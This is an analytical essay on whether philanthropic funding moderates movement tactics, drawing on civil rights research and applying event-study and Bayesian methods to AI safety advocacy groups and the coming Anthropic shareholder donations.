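If foundation money moderates a movement, the movement's tactics should change after the money arrives. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this on the American civil rights movement. They counted movement events in newspaper reports and compared the counts with outside donations to civil rights organizations over the same years. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they asked whether professional organizations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite funding had then co-opted or channeled it.

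The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald had argued that movements rise and fall with their resources, especially outside resources, and that external funding had contributed to Black mobilization. If they were right, grants should have grown before protest did, but Jenkins and Eckert found that mobilization came first.

### Funders who lead and funders who react

The order of protest and funding matters because a donor who responds to a protest can't have caused it. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) found an average of fewer than four Black protests a year in the New York Times index between 1948 and 1954, and a peak of 240 in 1965. The largest foundation, Ford, increased its support after that peak. Its grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent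 in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli studied the years from 1953 to 1990 and concluded that foundation patronage was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", as quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*.

A few small foundations funded civil rights groups before the wave of protest. In *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, Dobson (2014) describes how the New World Foundation, founded in 1954, paid for the lawsuits of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and later for conferences where the students behind the sit-ins shared information and planned strategy. The Field Foundation also supported the Legal Defense Fund in the 1950s. Foundations of this kind rarely gave more than $5,000 or $10,000 at a time, and most of the country's 12,000 foundations ignored the movement. The early funding was therefore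 too small to explain the wave of protest, and part of it helped the most confrontational groups.

Donors who arrive late can still influence what a movement does next. Jenkins and Eckert found that donors favored moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and concluded that the funding channeled organizations in a more moderate direction. Walker notes that most foundation support in their study went to professional groups like the Legal Defense Fund, which could simply mean that donors chose groups that were already moderate. Jenkins and Eckert also found grants to known militants that seemed intended to help them, and little sign that money distracted the movement from its more radical "Black power" agenda. Funding declined after 1973, once disruption had died down. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, by contrast, the NAACP's agenda changed after the Garland Fund decided what to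 pay for.

Protest fell after 1965 while Ford's grants were rising, as the channeling hypothesis predicts, but other causes could have produced the same decline. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in protest (on a logarithmic scale) without using any funding data. In their main model, each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent fewer protests, perhaps because people with allies in office have less need to march. A model with ten explanatory variables and only 50 years of data can easily fit well, so the close fit doesn't rule out an effect of funding. But it does show that someone who compares only grants and protests may mistake an effect of elections for an effect of grants.

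The results also depend on what counts as an event. Jenkins and colleagues counted marches, sit-ins, boycotts and other nonviolent protests but left out meetings and press releases, and found about seven protests a year between 1976 and 1997. A broader series of "movement-initiated" events, which Jenkins compiled earlier, contains 108 events for 1979 and 122 for 1980. If a movement replaced marches with press conferences, the broad count might not fall.

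In *Interorganizational Influences on the Founding of African American Organizations, 1955-1985*, Minkoff (1995) used that broader series to study when new national groups appeared. Considered alone, an extra $1 billion of foundation and corporate giving was associated with about 56 percent more new advocacy groups the following year. It had no clear relationship with the number of new protest groups, but her data include only 15 of those. This looks like field-shaping, but her funding figure covers giving to every cause. Both giving and advocacy also grew over the period, so they would have been correlated even if neither affected the other.

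Her results for protest show how fragile such findings can be. Without other controls, 100 more movement events were associated with about 27 percent more new advocacy groups two years later. After she adjusted for funding, education and the number of existing groups, the same increase was associated with about 36 percent fewer. She had 31 yearly observations. AI safety has far fewer years of data, so a researcher needs to compare groups within each year as well as across years.

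### How an event study works

An *event study* compares groups that a sudden change in funding affected with groups that it didn't. If tactics are scored by the percentage of a group's public acts that use outside tactics, then

*effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)*

Suppose a foundation closes. Over the next year, outside tactics rise from 20 to 35 percent of its former grantees' acts and from 30 to 38 percent of other groups' acts. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 15 − 8 = +7 percentage points. The channeling hypothesis usually predicts a positive number when a cautious funder leaves and a negative one when a cautious funder arrives.

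Statisticians call this calculation *difference-in-differences* when it uses one period before the change and one after. An event study usually repeats it for several periods on each side, which shows how quickly an effect appears and whether the two sets of groups were already diverging before the change.

The calculation works only if both sets would have changed by the same amount without the shock. This is the assumption of *parallel trends*. In the notation of *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), Y⁰ is the outcome without the shock, with subscripts for the earlier and later period. Averaging over groups, the assumption is

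average of (Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰) among the exposed = average of (Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰) among the unexposed

The two sets can start at different levels, as they do in the example. Nobody can observe the left side after the shock, so researchers check whether the trends were similar beforehand. They often accept the assumption if the earlier differences in trend aren't statistically significant, but *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) explains why this reasoning is invalid. Suppose the exposed groups drifted 5 points away from the others in the year before the shock, with a margin of error of 20 points. The true drift could be zero, but it could also be 25 points. The paper recommends *equivalence testing*, in which the researcher chooses the largest drift that would be harmless, say 3 points, and must then show that the actual drift was smaller. With only a handful of advocacy groups, hardly any data set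 would pass this test.

Groups must also not have reacted to a grant before the date that the researcher treats as its start. Statisticians call this *no anticipation*. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) points out that researchers use the term to mean that nobody changed their behavior because they knew about a plan. Its literal meaning, that the future can't affect the past, is always true. The researcher should therefore set the start date at the time when the group first hoped for the money.

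When exposed groups diverge from the others before a funding change, the cause may be anticipation, unequal trends or both. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) assumes limits on how large the anticipation could be and works out how much drift remains. In a simplified example, exposed groups gain 4 points on the others in the year before a funder leaves, and the gap reaches 14 points a year after the exit. If all 4 points are ordinary drift, two years of drift make 8 points, and the exit accounts for the other 6. If groups knew the exit was coming, and their early reaction explains 1 to 3 of the 4 points, the drift is only 1 to 3 points a year and the effect is 8 to 12 points.

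Finally, nothing else that affects the two sets differently can happen at the same time.

### Four changes before 2025, and one pause

AI safety funding changed sharply several times before the end of 2025. Most of these changes are poorly suited to an event study, for different reasons.

| Change | Date | Size | Groups clearly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's first large AI grants | 2015–2017 | From $1.2 million to $30 million each | Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new center at Berkeley, OpenAI |
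| Vitalik Buterin's gift | 2021 | About $500 million | FLI |
| Collapse of FTX | November 2022 | About $160 million in commitments by that September | Center for AI Safety, Alignment Research Center, Lightcone |
| Open Philanthropy's pause | November–December 2022 | Most new grants on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism | Applicants, and grantees due for renewal |
| Good Ventures' withdrawal | 2024 | Less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking | Lightcone, work on digital minds, some right-of-center AI policy |

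Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute about $1.2 million in August 2015 for research grants. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI was a developer, so its conduct is weak evidence about advocacy groups, and the Berkeley center had no earlier tactics to compare because it was new.

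FLI did not obviously become quieter after Open Philanthropy funded it. It had published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons a few weeks before the grant. In November 2017, while still receiving money from Open Philanthropy, it released *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones massacre students. The film was part of one of the most alarming public campaigns about AI of that decade. Stuart Russell, who led the new Berkeley center that was also an early recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, appeared at the end of it.

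But the campaign was about weapons, and a funder who feared a backlash against AI safety research may not have minded it. FLI also depended little on Open Philanthropy, because Elon Musk had pledged FLI $10 million that January. A better test would track what FLI said each year about losing control of AI and compare it with what groups without an Open Philanthropy grant said. In 2015 there were very few such groups, and many of them hoped to get a grant.

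Buterin's gift of shiba inu tokens to FLI is the closest thing the field has to a random windfall, because FLI's own plans can't have caused the jump in the tokens' price. FLI turned toward political advocacy after the gift.

FLI's lobbying after the gift is what we would expect if other donors had been holding it back, but also if it had always wanted to lobby and lacked the money. The gift therefore can't separate the effect of independence from the effect of having more money. It also affected essentially one organization, so any estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else changed at FLI in those years.

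FTX collapsed because of events at the exchange, not because of anything its grantees said in public. Its collapse is therefore a better test than most funding losses of whether advocacy follows changes in funding. When a funder drops a group for being too outspoken, for example, a researcher who mistakes the effect for the cause will conclude that losing a funder makes groups outspoken.

The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX's entities between May and September 2022, according to lawyers for the bankrupt company. Six months after FTX collapsed, the center organized a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The Alignment Research Center had received $1.25 million, which it said it would return, and it continued its technical research. Lightcone had received about $5 million and continued to run LessWrong. These three organizations already did such different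 work that an average of their responses would mean little.

In the same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future. One reason was that the collapse of FTX had left more projects competing for Open Philanthropy's money. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) also cites the fall in Meta's stock price, the growth of the community and the rise in Open Philanthropy's own spending. Staff could still make urgent grants, especially small ones. The pause ended around the new year, after staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from funds associated with FTX, to decide how good a project now had to be to get funding.

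Open Philanthropy's pause lasted only weeks, but its higher standard for grants stayed in place afterward. That standard applied to everyone who sought its funding, so a researcher can't treat grantees who avoided the pause as unaffected.

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas. Open Philanthropy told the affected grantees before it told the public, so a comparison that starts at the public announcement starts too late. Lightcone asked the public for donations later that year, and Oliver Habryka warned about criticizing Good Ventures that November. He had less to lose by then, which fits the idea that dependence keeps people quiet, although he was already a critic.

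The withdrawal fails two of the conditions for an event study. Good Ventures chose which areas to leave partly based on how much of its owners' energy they took up, so controversy may have affected the funding. Open Philanthropy also warned that any grant likely to demand Good Ventures' attention would now have to meet a higher standard. Grantees in areas that kept their funding could take that as a reason to avoid controversy. If they became quieter while the dropped groups stayed the same, the formula would wrongly show the dropped groups becoming bolder.

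Good Ventures reopened some of these areas in October 2025, which gives researchers a second chance to test whether advocacy follows funding. If a group became more outspoken after losing the prospect of funding in 2024, then milder after the prospect returned, a general trend would be much harder to credit as the explanation.

### The turns to public advocacy

Four of the best-known shifts to public advocacy came between March 2023 and January 2024. The organizations involved had very different funding.

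FLI published its letter on 22 March 2023, about two years after Buterin's gift and eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, FLI asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The gift probably helps explain why FLI had the staff and freedom to run such a campaign, and the release of GPT-4 explains its timing. Open Philanthropy last made a grant to FLI in 2018, so FLI was not risking a renewal by publishing the letter.

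The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $5 million in 2022 and continued to support it in 2023.

Scored on the scales for tactics, the two documents differ in an interesting way:

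| | Form | Demand | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The group funded by Open Philanthropy made the weaker demand, as the channeling hypothesis predicts, but used the more alarming language. Scoring its demand as 1 is generous, since the statement named no policy. The center had an obvious reason to leave one out, since the heads of AI companies were unlikely to sign a call to stop their own work, so its funder may have had nothing to do with the choice. The statement is still a clear counterexample to the claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees could not talk about extinction in public.

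PauseAI began as a volunteer group in the same month as the statement, and FLI later became its largest funder. An event study can't include PauseAI because it didn't exist before the shocks of 2022. A researcher can instead count how many groups of each kind start each year, as Minkoff did. PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy both started without a large foundation's backing, though the center's closure shows that an advocacy group may need such backing to last.

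The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best case for a study of timing, since it existed long before any of these shocks and changed direction completely. In January 2024, it published a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. The change had begun by March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in *Time* magazine a week after FLI's letter, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest models.

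MIRI's funding history seems at first to fit the channeling hypothesis well. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. For most of this time, MIRI did technical research, much of it unpublished. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and more than $4 million from Buterin. The last large Open Philanthropy grant then ran out, and MIRI began telling the public that superintelligence would kill everyone.

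But MIRI had cut its outreach in 2013, three years before the first of these grants. It had also announced at the end of 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed. An organization that expects disaster, and no longer expects to prevent it through research, has good reason to try persuasion. By the time MIRI turned to persuasion, it had lost faith in its research and gained independent funding, its grant had ended, and ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. We can't tell from the order of events which of these four changes mattered.

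MIRI's internal records might show whether funding kept it from public advocacy. If its leaders discussed a public campaign in 2019 and rejected it because of Open Philanthropy, that would be strong evidence of self-censorship. If nobody proposed one until the research had failed, funding was probably not the obstacle. Yudkowsky's public writing also provides a rough check. He was already predicting disaster in very strong terms on LessWrong in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so the public reaction to ChatGPT can't have created his message, though it did give him a much larger audience.

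### Nineteen days in November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anyone who compares AI safety groups in early 2022 with the same groups in 2023 will therefore see the loss of a large funder, Open Philanthropy's pause and a sudden rise in public interest all at once.

Suppose outside tactics rise from 20 to 44 percent of the acts of groups that had FTX money. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that losing the funder added 24 points. But if outside tactics also rise from 25 to 43 percent among groups without FTX money, 18 of those points would have happened anyway, and the estimate drops to 6 points.

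This removes the effect of ChatGPT only if ChatGPT affected both sets equally, which is unlikely. Journalists and lawmakers wanted to talk to policy groups after its release, while a mathematical research group could go on as before. If FTX had funded mostly policy groups, some of ChatGPT's effect would remain after the subtraction, and a researcher could mistake it for an effect of funding. Researchers should therefore compare policy groups with policy groups and laboratories with laboratories.

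The comparison groups are a worse problem. An ideal comparison group would have received no money from FTX and needed none from Open Philanthropy. FLI and MIRI come close, because cryptocurrency had made both comparatively rich, but they are also the two established groups that became most outspoken in 2023. If outside tactics rose by 30 points at groups like these and by 24 at groups that FTX had funded, the estimate would be −6. Losing a funder would then seem to have made groups quieter, when the estimate would mostly reflect how unusual FLI and MIRI are.

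It isn't clear whether the channeling hypothesis predicts that groups would become more or less outspoken after FTX collapsed. A group that had been holding back to please FTX might have felt free to speak. However, most groups that lost FTX's money needed to replace it, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor left. For a group with $400,000 from each of the two and $200,000 from small donors, dependence on the largest funder would have risen from 0.4 to 0.67. If Open Philanthropy preferred moderate tactics, this group had more reason than before to be careful. It also had reason to avoid attention because bankruptcy lawyers might ask for FTX's money back.

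A study should therefore separate groups that went looking for a new large donor from groups that had enough savings to wait. If dependence moderates tactics, the groups that were looking should have become milder compared with the others. If the collapse simply freed people to speak, both kinds of group should have become bolder.

Renewal dates offer a cleaner comparison. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants happened to end during the pause, while others had a year or more to run. Both sets of groups had the same funder and saw the same public excitement about ChatGPT, but only those with expiring grants were unsure whether they could pay their staff. If those groups were noticeably quieter in early 2023, fear for their funding would be a likely explanation. The researcher should compare groups by the end dates in their original agreements, because Open Philanthropy could still make urgent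 grants during the pause. Its staff may have given these to the groups they liked best, so a comparison using end dates that include those grants could reflect staff preferences.

There may be too few groups for these tests. Suppose three advocacy groups lost a large share of their income when FTX collapsed and nine similar groups didn't. If the groups' scores for outside tactics have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each group's earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if that effect were at least about 30 points. Most funders are unlikely to cause an effect that large.

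Adding more groups that didn't lose money would barely help. Even with an unlimited number of them, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be about 26 points, because the result would still depend on the peculiarities of the three organizations that did lose money. Alvarez and Ferman (2023) explain in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* that estimates of this kind are not consistent, meaning they don't converge on the true effect as the rest of the sample grows. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) add in *Inference with few treated units* that the usual margins of error may also be unreliable, even in large samples.

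One alternative is a *permutation test*. The researcher supposes that a different three of the 12 groups lost their money, recalculates the effect, and repeats this for all 220 possible trios. If the real trio gives one of the two or three largest effects, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test treats every trio as equally likely to have had FTX's money, while FTX's grantmakers favored ambitious new projects, which might have become more outspoken in 2023 anyway.

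With so few groups, their private records from those 19 days may be more useful than statistics about the following year. A group that canceled a campaign on 20 November 2022, or drafted a bolder one, was not responding to the release of ChatGPT. Board minutes, budgets and emails could show what people wanted to do after FTX collapsed but before ChatGPT came out. Some groups may still have been reacting to progress in AI, because some people in the field had seen systems that the public had not. The Alignment Research Center, which had taken FTX's money, tested GPT-4 before its release.

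## Weighing the evidence and designing a decisive study

Comparisons between groups, grantees' testimony and the timing of advocacy all provide weak evidence about whether funding moderated tactics. To combine them, a researcher needs to estimate each one's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis of moderation were true than if it were false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Just counting how many pieces of evidence point the same way would ignore how strongly each one does.

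### Tracing a single decision

Political scientists call the detailed reconstruction of one case *process tracing*, and two of its tests are useful here.

In a *hoop test*, researchers look for something that must be true if the hypothesis is true. If a group canceled a protest to please a funder, someone in the group must have thought beforehand that the funder would mind. If the emails and interviews contain no sign of this, self-censorship becomes a poor explanation. Finding such a sign would be only weak evidence of self-censorship, because people who depend on a grant think about the funder anyway.

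A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a draft article calls for a ban on superintelligence, a grantmaker comments that this would make renewal difficult, and the next version asks for audits. The writer might have been planning the change already, but that would be quite a coincidence. With made-up figures, the two tests compare like this:

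| Evidence | Chance of finding it if funding changed the decision | Chance if it didn't | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone worried about the funder beforehand (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| A draft changed after a funder's comment (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |

Failing to find a draft that shows pressure from a funder barely counts against the claim, because most pressure leaves no such draft, especially if grantees guess what a funder wants. Finding one would be strong evidence about one decision by one group, but it wouldn't make it 20 times likelier that funding moderated the average grantee.

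### Multiplying weak evidence

For the average grantee, a researcher has to combine the weaker evidence. The rule is

*new odds = old odds × ratio for comparisons × ratio for testimony × ratio for timing*

The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Take someone who starts with even odds that large donors made the advocacy groups they funded noticeably less confrontational. Milder demands among funded groups might have a 60 percent chance of appearing if this is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, since selection would produce them too. That is a ratio of 1.5. The complaints about funders might have chances of 60 and 30 percent, a ratio of 2. The turns to public advocacy in 2023 fit either view about equally well, so timing gets a 1. Then

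1 × 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3

or odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

This multiplication counts some evidence twice if the comparison and the testimony rest on the same few cases, and in AI safety they partly do. PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy appear in the comparison as groups that Open Philanthropy refused, and people from both have also complained about funders. Once we know that a funder refused an outspoken group, a complaint from its director is fairly likely either way. The chance of hearing the complaints might then be 72 percent if funding moderates groups and 60 percent if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.2. The odds fall to 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 to 1, or 64 percent. If the testimony adds nothing to the comparison, they fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

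The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 4 against the hypothesis would reach 43 percent by the first calculation and 31 percent by the second. Two people could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether moderation happened. More stories about the same groups wouldn't do much to resolve that disagreement. They need new cases, and Anthropic's stock market listing should soon provide some.

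### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of shares meant for public benefit:

| Pool | Approximate value | When it could be spent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November | No timetable |
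| Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts | $23 billion and $53 billion, at $95 a share | After a lockup of up to 180 days |
| Pledges by the seven cofounders | $112 billion at the offer price | After a lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares free earlier |

Most staff therefore cannot give away most of their shares until about May 2027. The cofounders have pledged 80 percent of their stakes, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and nobody has announced who will get the money. Much of it may go to global health, animal welfare or workers who lose their jobs to AI.

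Some of the funding may also be hard to trace. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike a private foundation it has no minimum payout and no public tax return, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and won't use its equity for lobbying or political giving. If the fund supports researchers but no lobbyists, that promise may be why.

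Employees can put their gifts into donor-advised funds, where the money can sit for years. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich called these funds "a scandal" for that reason. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger was less worried because he understood that they pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Reich replied that, despite this average, some people leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime. A researcher should therefore date a gift from the day the nonprofit learns of it, not the day the employee gets a tax deduction.

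### Coefficient Giving and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving hopes to advise many of the new donors. It offers free advice to people who want to give large amounts, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported when the organization changed its name. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger told Asterisk that he expected some deference from new donors to organizations like his, but "well under 50 percent".

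The remaining donors may not choose charities themselves. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post by someone who has worked with major donors, reports that most of the incoming donors its author had talked to wanted a fund manager they could trust. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers. If both are right, thousands of newly rich employees could rely on the judgment of a few dozen people.

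Coefficient is already expanding the field before the listing pays out. It committed $352 million to its AI safety work in August 2026 alone, partly so that organizations would be large enough to use the new donors' money well. Around the same time, it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes funding that ranges from $200,000 to develop an idea to more than $200 million for an established team. Founders can also propose ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list.

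Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open attempt to shape the field, though not necessarily to make it more moderate. An earlier Coefficient post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, listed policy advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps Coefficient wanted to fill. But *Project Tailwind* presents as models the certifiers, accident investigators and auditors of other industries, all of whom work mainly through inside tactics. A founder who reads that page and plans an auditing firm instead of a campaign may never feel any pressure.

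### Will the new donors avoid critics of AI companies?

Critics think philanthropic funding has moderated the tactics of AI safety organizations. Transformer quotes a forum commenter's prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and says PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much of the money. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a cycle that requires no bad intentions, in which effective altruists decide that AI safety is important, some of them join AI companies and get rich, and their donations then support the organizations that are supposed to evaluate those companies.

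The same worry has a financial version. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of AI companies. An organization that persuaded governments to slow AI down might shrink the fortunes that pay its staff. Anthropic's cofounders may also keep an interest in the company after giving their shares away. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, describes a plan under which they jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can keep a say in those votes after giving away 98 percent of their shares.

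However, some Anthropic employees are as alarmed as the activists. When a researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards. That gift is weaker evidence because a company can easily support a group whose policies it likes, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff will fund people who protest outside its office.

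A few of them might be enough. One ten-thousandth of the staff's $23 billion is $2.3 million, more than the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. Even if the critics are right about 99 percent of that money, the other 1 percent, spread over ten years, would provide $23 million a year, slightly more than the rough estimate of $20 million for all direct AI safety advocacy. Outside groups could then double in size even as their share of the field shrank.

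The critics' prediction is about which groups funders choose, not whether groups will change themselves to attract the money. On the second question, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is".

### A study that could start now

Unlike the earlier funding changes, the lockups give researchers a date that is roughly known in advance and that no advocacy group could have influenced. But a study with records starting in May 2027, or even today, would start too late. According to Transformer, people on the effective altruism forum were discussing a windfall from Anthropic in early December 2025, so some groups may have been preparing for it since then.

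The study should therefore fix its list of groups as of 30 November 2025. A list of about 40 organizations that try to influence AI policy is realistic if it includes groups outside the United States. The study should keep every group on the list, even if one closes, merges or becomes embarrassing. New organizations, including any that Tailwind funds, should go on a second list for measuring changes in the whole field.

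Coders who don't know who funds each group would score its public acts from January 2024 onward on the scales for form, demand and language. They would also note which company each act criticizes, because a donor with Anthropic shares may mind criticism of Anthropic more than criticism of Google. The researchers would put the scores in a public archive before the staff lockup ends, so that nobody could adjust the baseline after seeing who got money.

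Researchers also need to decide which groups are exposed to the new money, using only facts from before December 2025. Shared board members and past donations from Anthropic's staff would be reasonable signs of exposure. Comparing groups that later win gifts with those that don't would bring back the problem of selection. The records should also include how much each group depends on its existing funders, because a $1 million gift could make one group dependent on Anthropic's staff and free another from its dependence on Good Ventures.

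**The analysis plan.** A published plan would name one main outcome, such as the percentage of a group's acts that use outside tactics, along with the dates, the exposed groups and the treatment of closures. Otherwise there are too many ways to find something. Three scales, two definitions of exposure and two start dates allow 12 tests. If the tests were independent and funding had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent level would be

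1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

**Refused applications.** Funders' own files won't be enough to show why applications failed. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission to Tailwind, and it automatically rejects those that seem unrelated to catastrophic risk or written by AI. An applicant who hears nothing could easily blame their politics when the proposal was rejected because it seemed AI-written. Applicants should give the researchers a dated copy of each proposal when they send it, and funders should record the reason for each refusal when they make it. Manifund, a funding platform that *AI safety funder bulletin* describes as entirely public, could supply the first cases.

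Researchers would conduct confidential interviews. Every six months, directors would deposit a sealed plan for the coming year, stating what they intended to do with their present money and what they would do with twice as much from small donors. If a director planned three protests in January and held none after a large gift, the interviewer could ask why and request the drafts and emails. Forty organizations have too few staff for a list experiment, which would hide individual answers, so the researchers would have to earn people's trust.

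**Unrelated outcomes.** The researchers should check outcomes that should not change when the money arrives. A donor's interest in Anthropic gives a group no reason to soften what it writes about nuclear war, for example, or to change the length of its press releases. If exposed groups become milder about nuclear war as well, the cause may be a general change in style or a drift in the coders' standards. It could also be an editor paid from the new grant, in which case the funding did moderate the group, and the interviews should reveal this. The researchers should also rerun the analysis with a false date, such as May 2025. An apparent effect at that date would mean that the exposed groups were already diverging from the others.

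### Results to predict in advance

The plan should also state what each explanation predicts for this particular wave of money, before anyone sees the data:

| Explanation | December 2025 to May 2027 | June 2027 to the end of 2028 | Refused applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Exposed groups change no more than others | Mild groups get more money, and tactics stay the same | Already bolder in 2025, and still are |
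| Transformation after a grant | Little difference | Exposed groups become milder as gifts arrive | Don't become milder |
| Anticipation | Groups that hope for gifts become milder | Little further change | Became milder before applying |
| Field-shaping | The 40 groups hold steady | New groups mostly use inside tactics, or outside groups lose staff | Some campaigns never start |
| Enlargement | No change | Funded groups do more of everything in the same proportions | Stay small and do the same work |
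| Funders follow movements | Some groups or topics grow | Money goes to whatever grew | Come mostly from groups and topics that hadn't grown |
| Shared belief | Tactics follow what staff believe | The same, whoever gives | Change along with funded groups that share their beliefs |
| Donors who want confrontation | Little difference | Funded groups become bolder | Don't become bolder |

The last row belongs in the plan because some of the new donors may want more pressure on AI companies, including their own. The researchers should ask donors beforehand which tactics they favor and report results separately for each group, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

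### What 40 groups can show

Suppose 20 groups are exposed and 20 are not. With the same standard deviation (25 percentage points) and correlation (0.8) as in the earlier examples, adjusting for each group's earlier score leaves an unexplained spread of 15 points. The smallest effect that the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is then

2.8 × 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 13 points

This would be a fall from 40 percent of a group's acts to 27 percent, or about a third of its outside work. If only 10 groups were exposed and 30 were not, the smallest detectable effect would be about 15 percentage points.

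With 20 groups on each side, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That result would be about 150 times more likely if funding had no effect than if it lowered outside tactics by 15 points, which is far stronger evidence than anything now available. However, it would be less than twice as likely with no effect as with a 5-point drop. The study could nearly settle whether the money greatly moderates these groups, but it couldn't rule out a slight moderation, and it would provide little evidence about what Open Philanthropy's grants did in 2017.

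All of this assumes that exposed and unexposed groups would have changed in the same way without the money. A lottery would make that assumption much safer. If a fund had 40 applicants it considered equally good and enough money for 20, it could draw lots, and the losers would be a fair comparison for the winners. This would be more reliable than comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff score, though it would still miss any changes that groups made beforehand in the hope of winning a grant.

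### Who could run it

The researchers should not need money from the people they are studying. That excludes much of the AI safety field and academics who hope for a grant from it. The best candidates are probably sociologists or political scientists who study social movements and are paid by a university or a public research agency. They could promise not to accept money from the funders during the study or for two years afterward.

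The study would be affordable. If 40 groups each produce 50 public acts a year for five years, coders will have 10,000 acts to score. If two coders each spend ten minutes on every act, the scoring would take about 3,300 hours, or a little under two years of one person's full-time work. Interviews and financial records would add to the cost, but the total would still be very small compared with the grants under study.

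The study would be hard to keep independent because it needs records from the funders, who alone know whom they refused and why. Before anyone knew the results, Coefficient, Longview and the other funders would have to sign an agreement to share those records. The agreement could let them correct factual errors but not veto publication. A journal could also review the plan first and commit to publishing the paper whatever the results, even dull ones.

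Finally, the researchers could invite a grantmaker at Coefficient and a critic like Holly Elmore to comment on the plan before the lockup ends. Each would write down which result would change their mind. If either couldn't name one, it would be better for the researchers to know that before they pay for 3,300 hours of coding.
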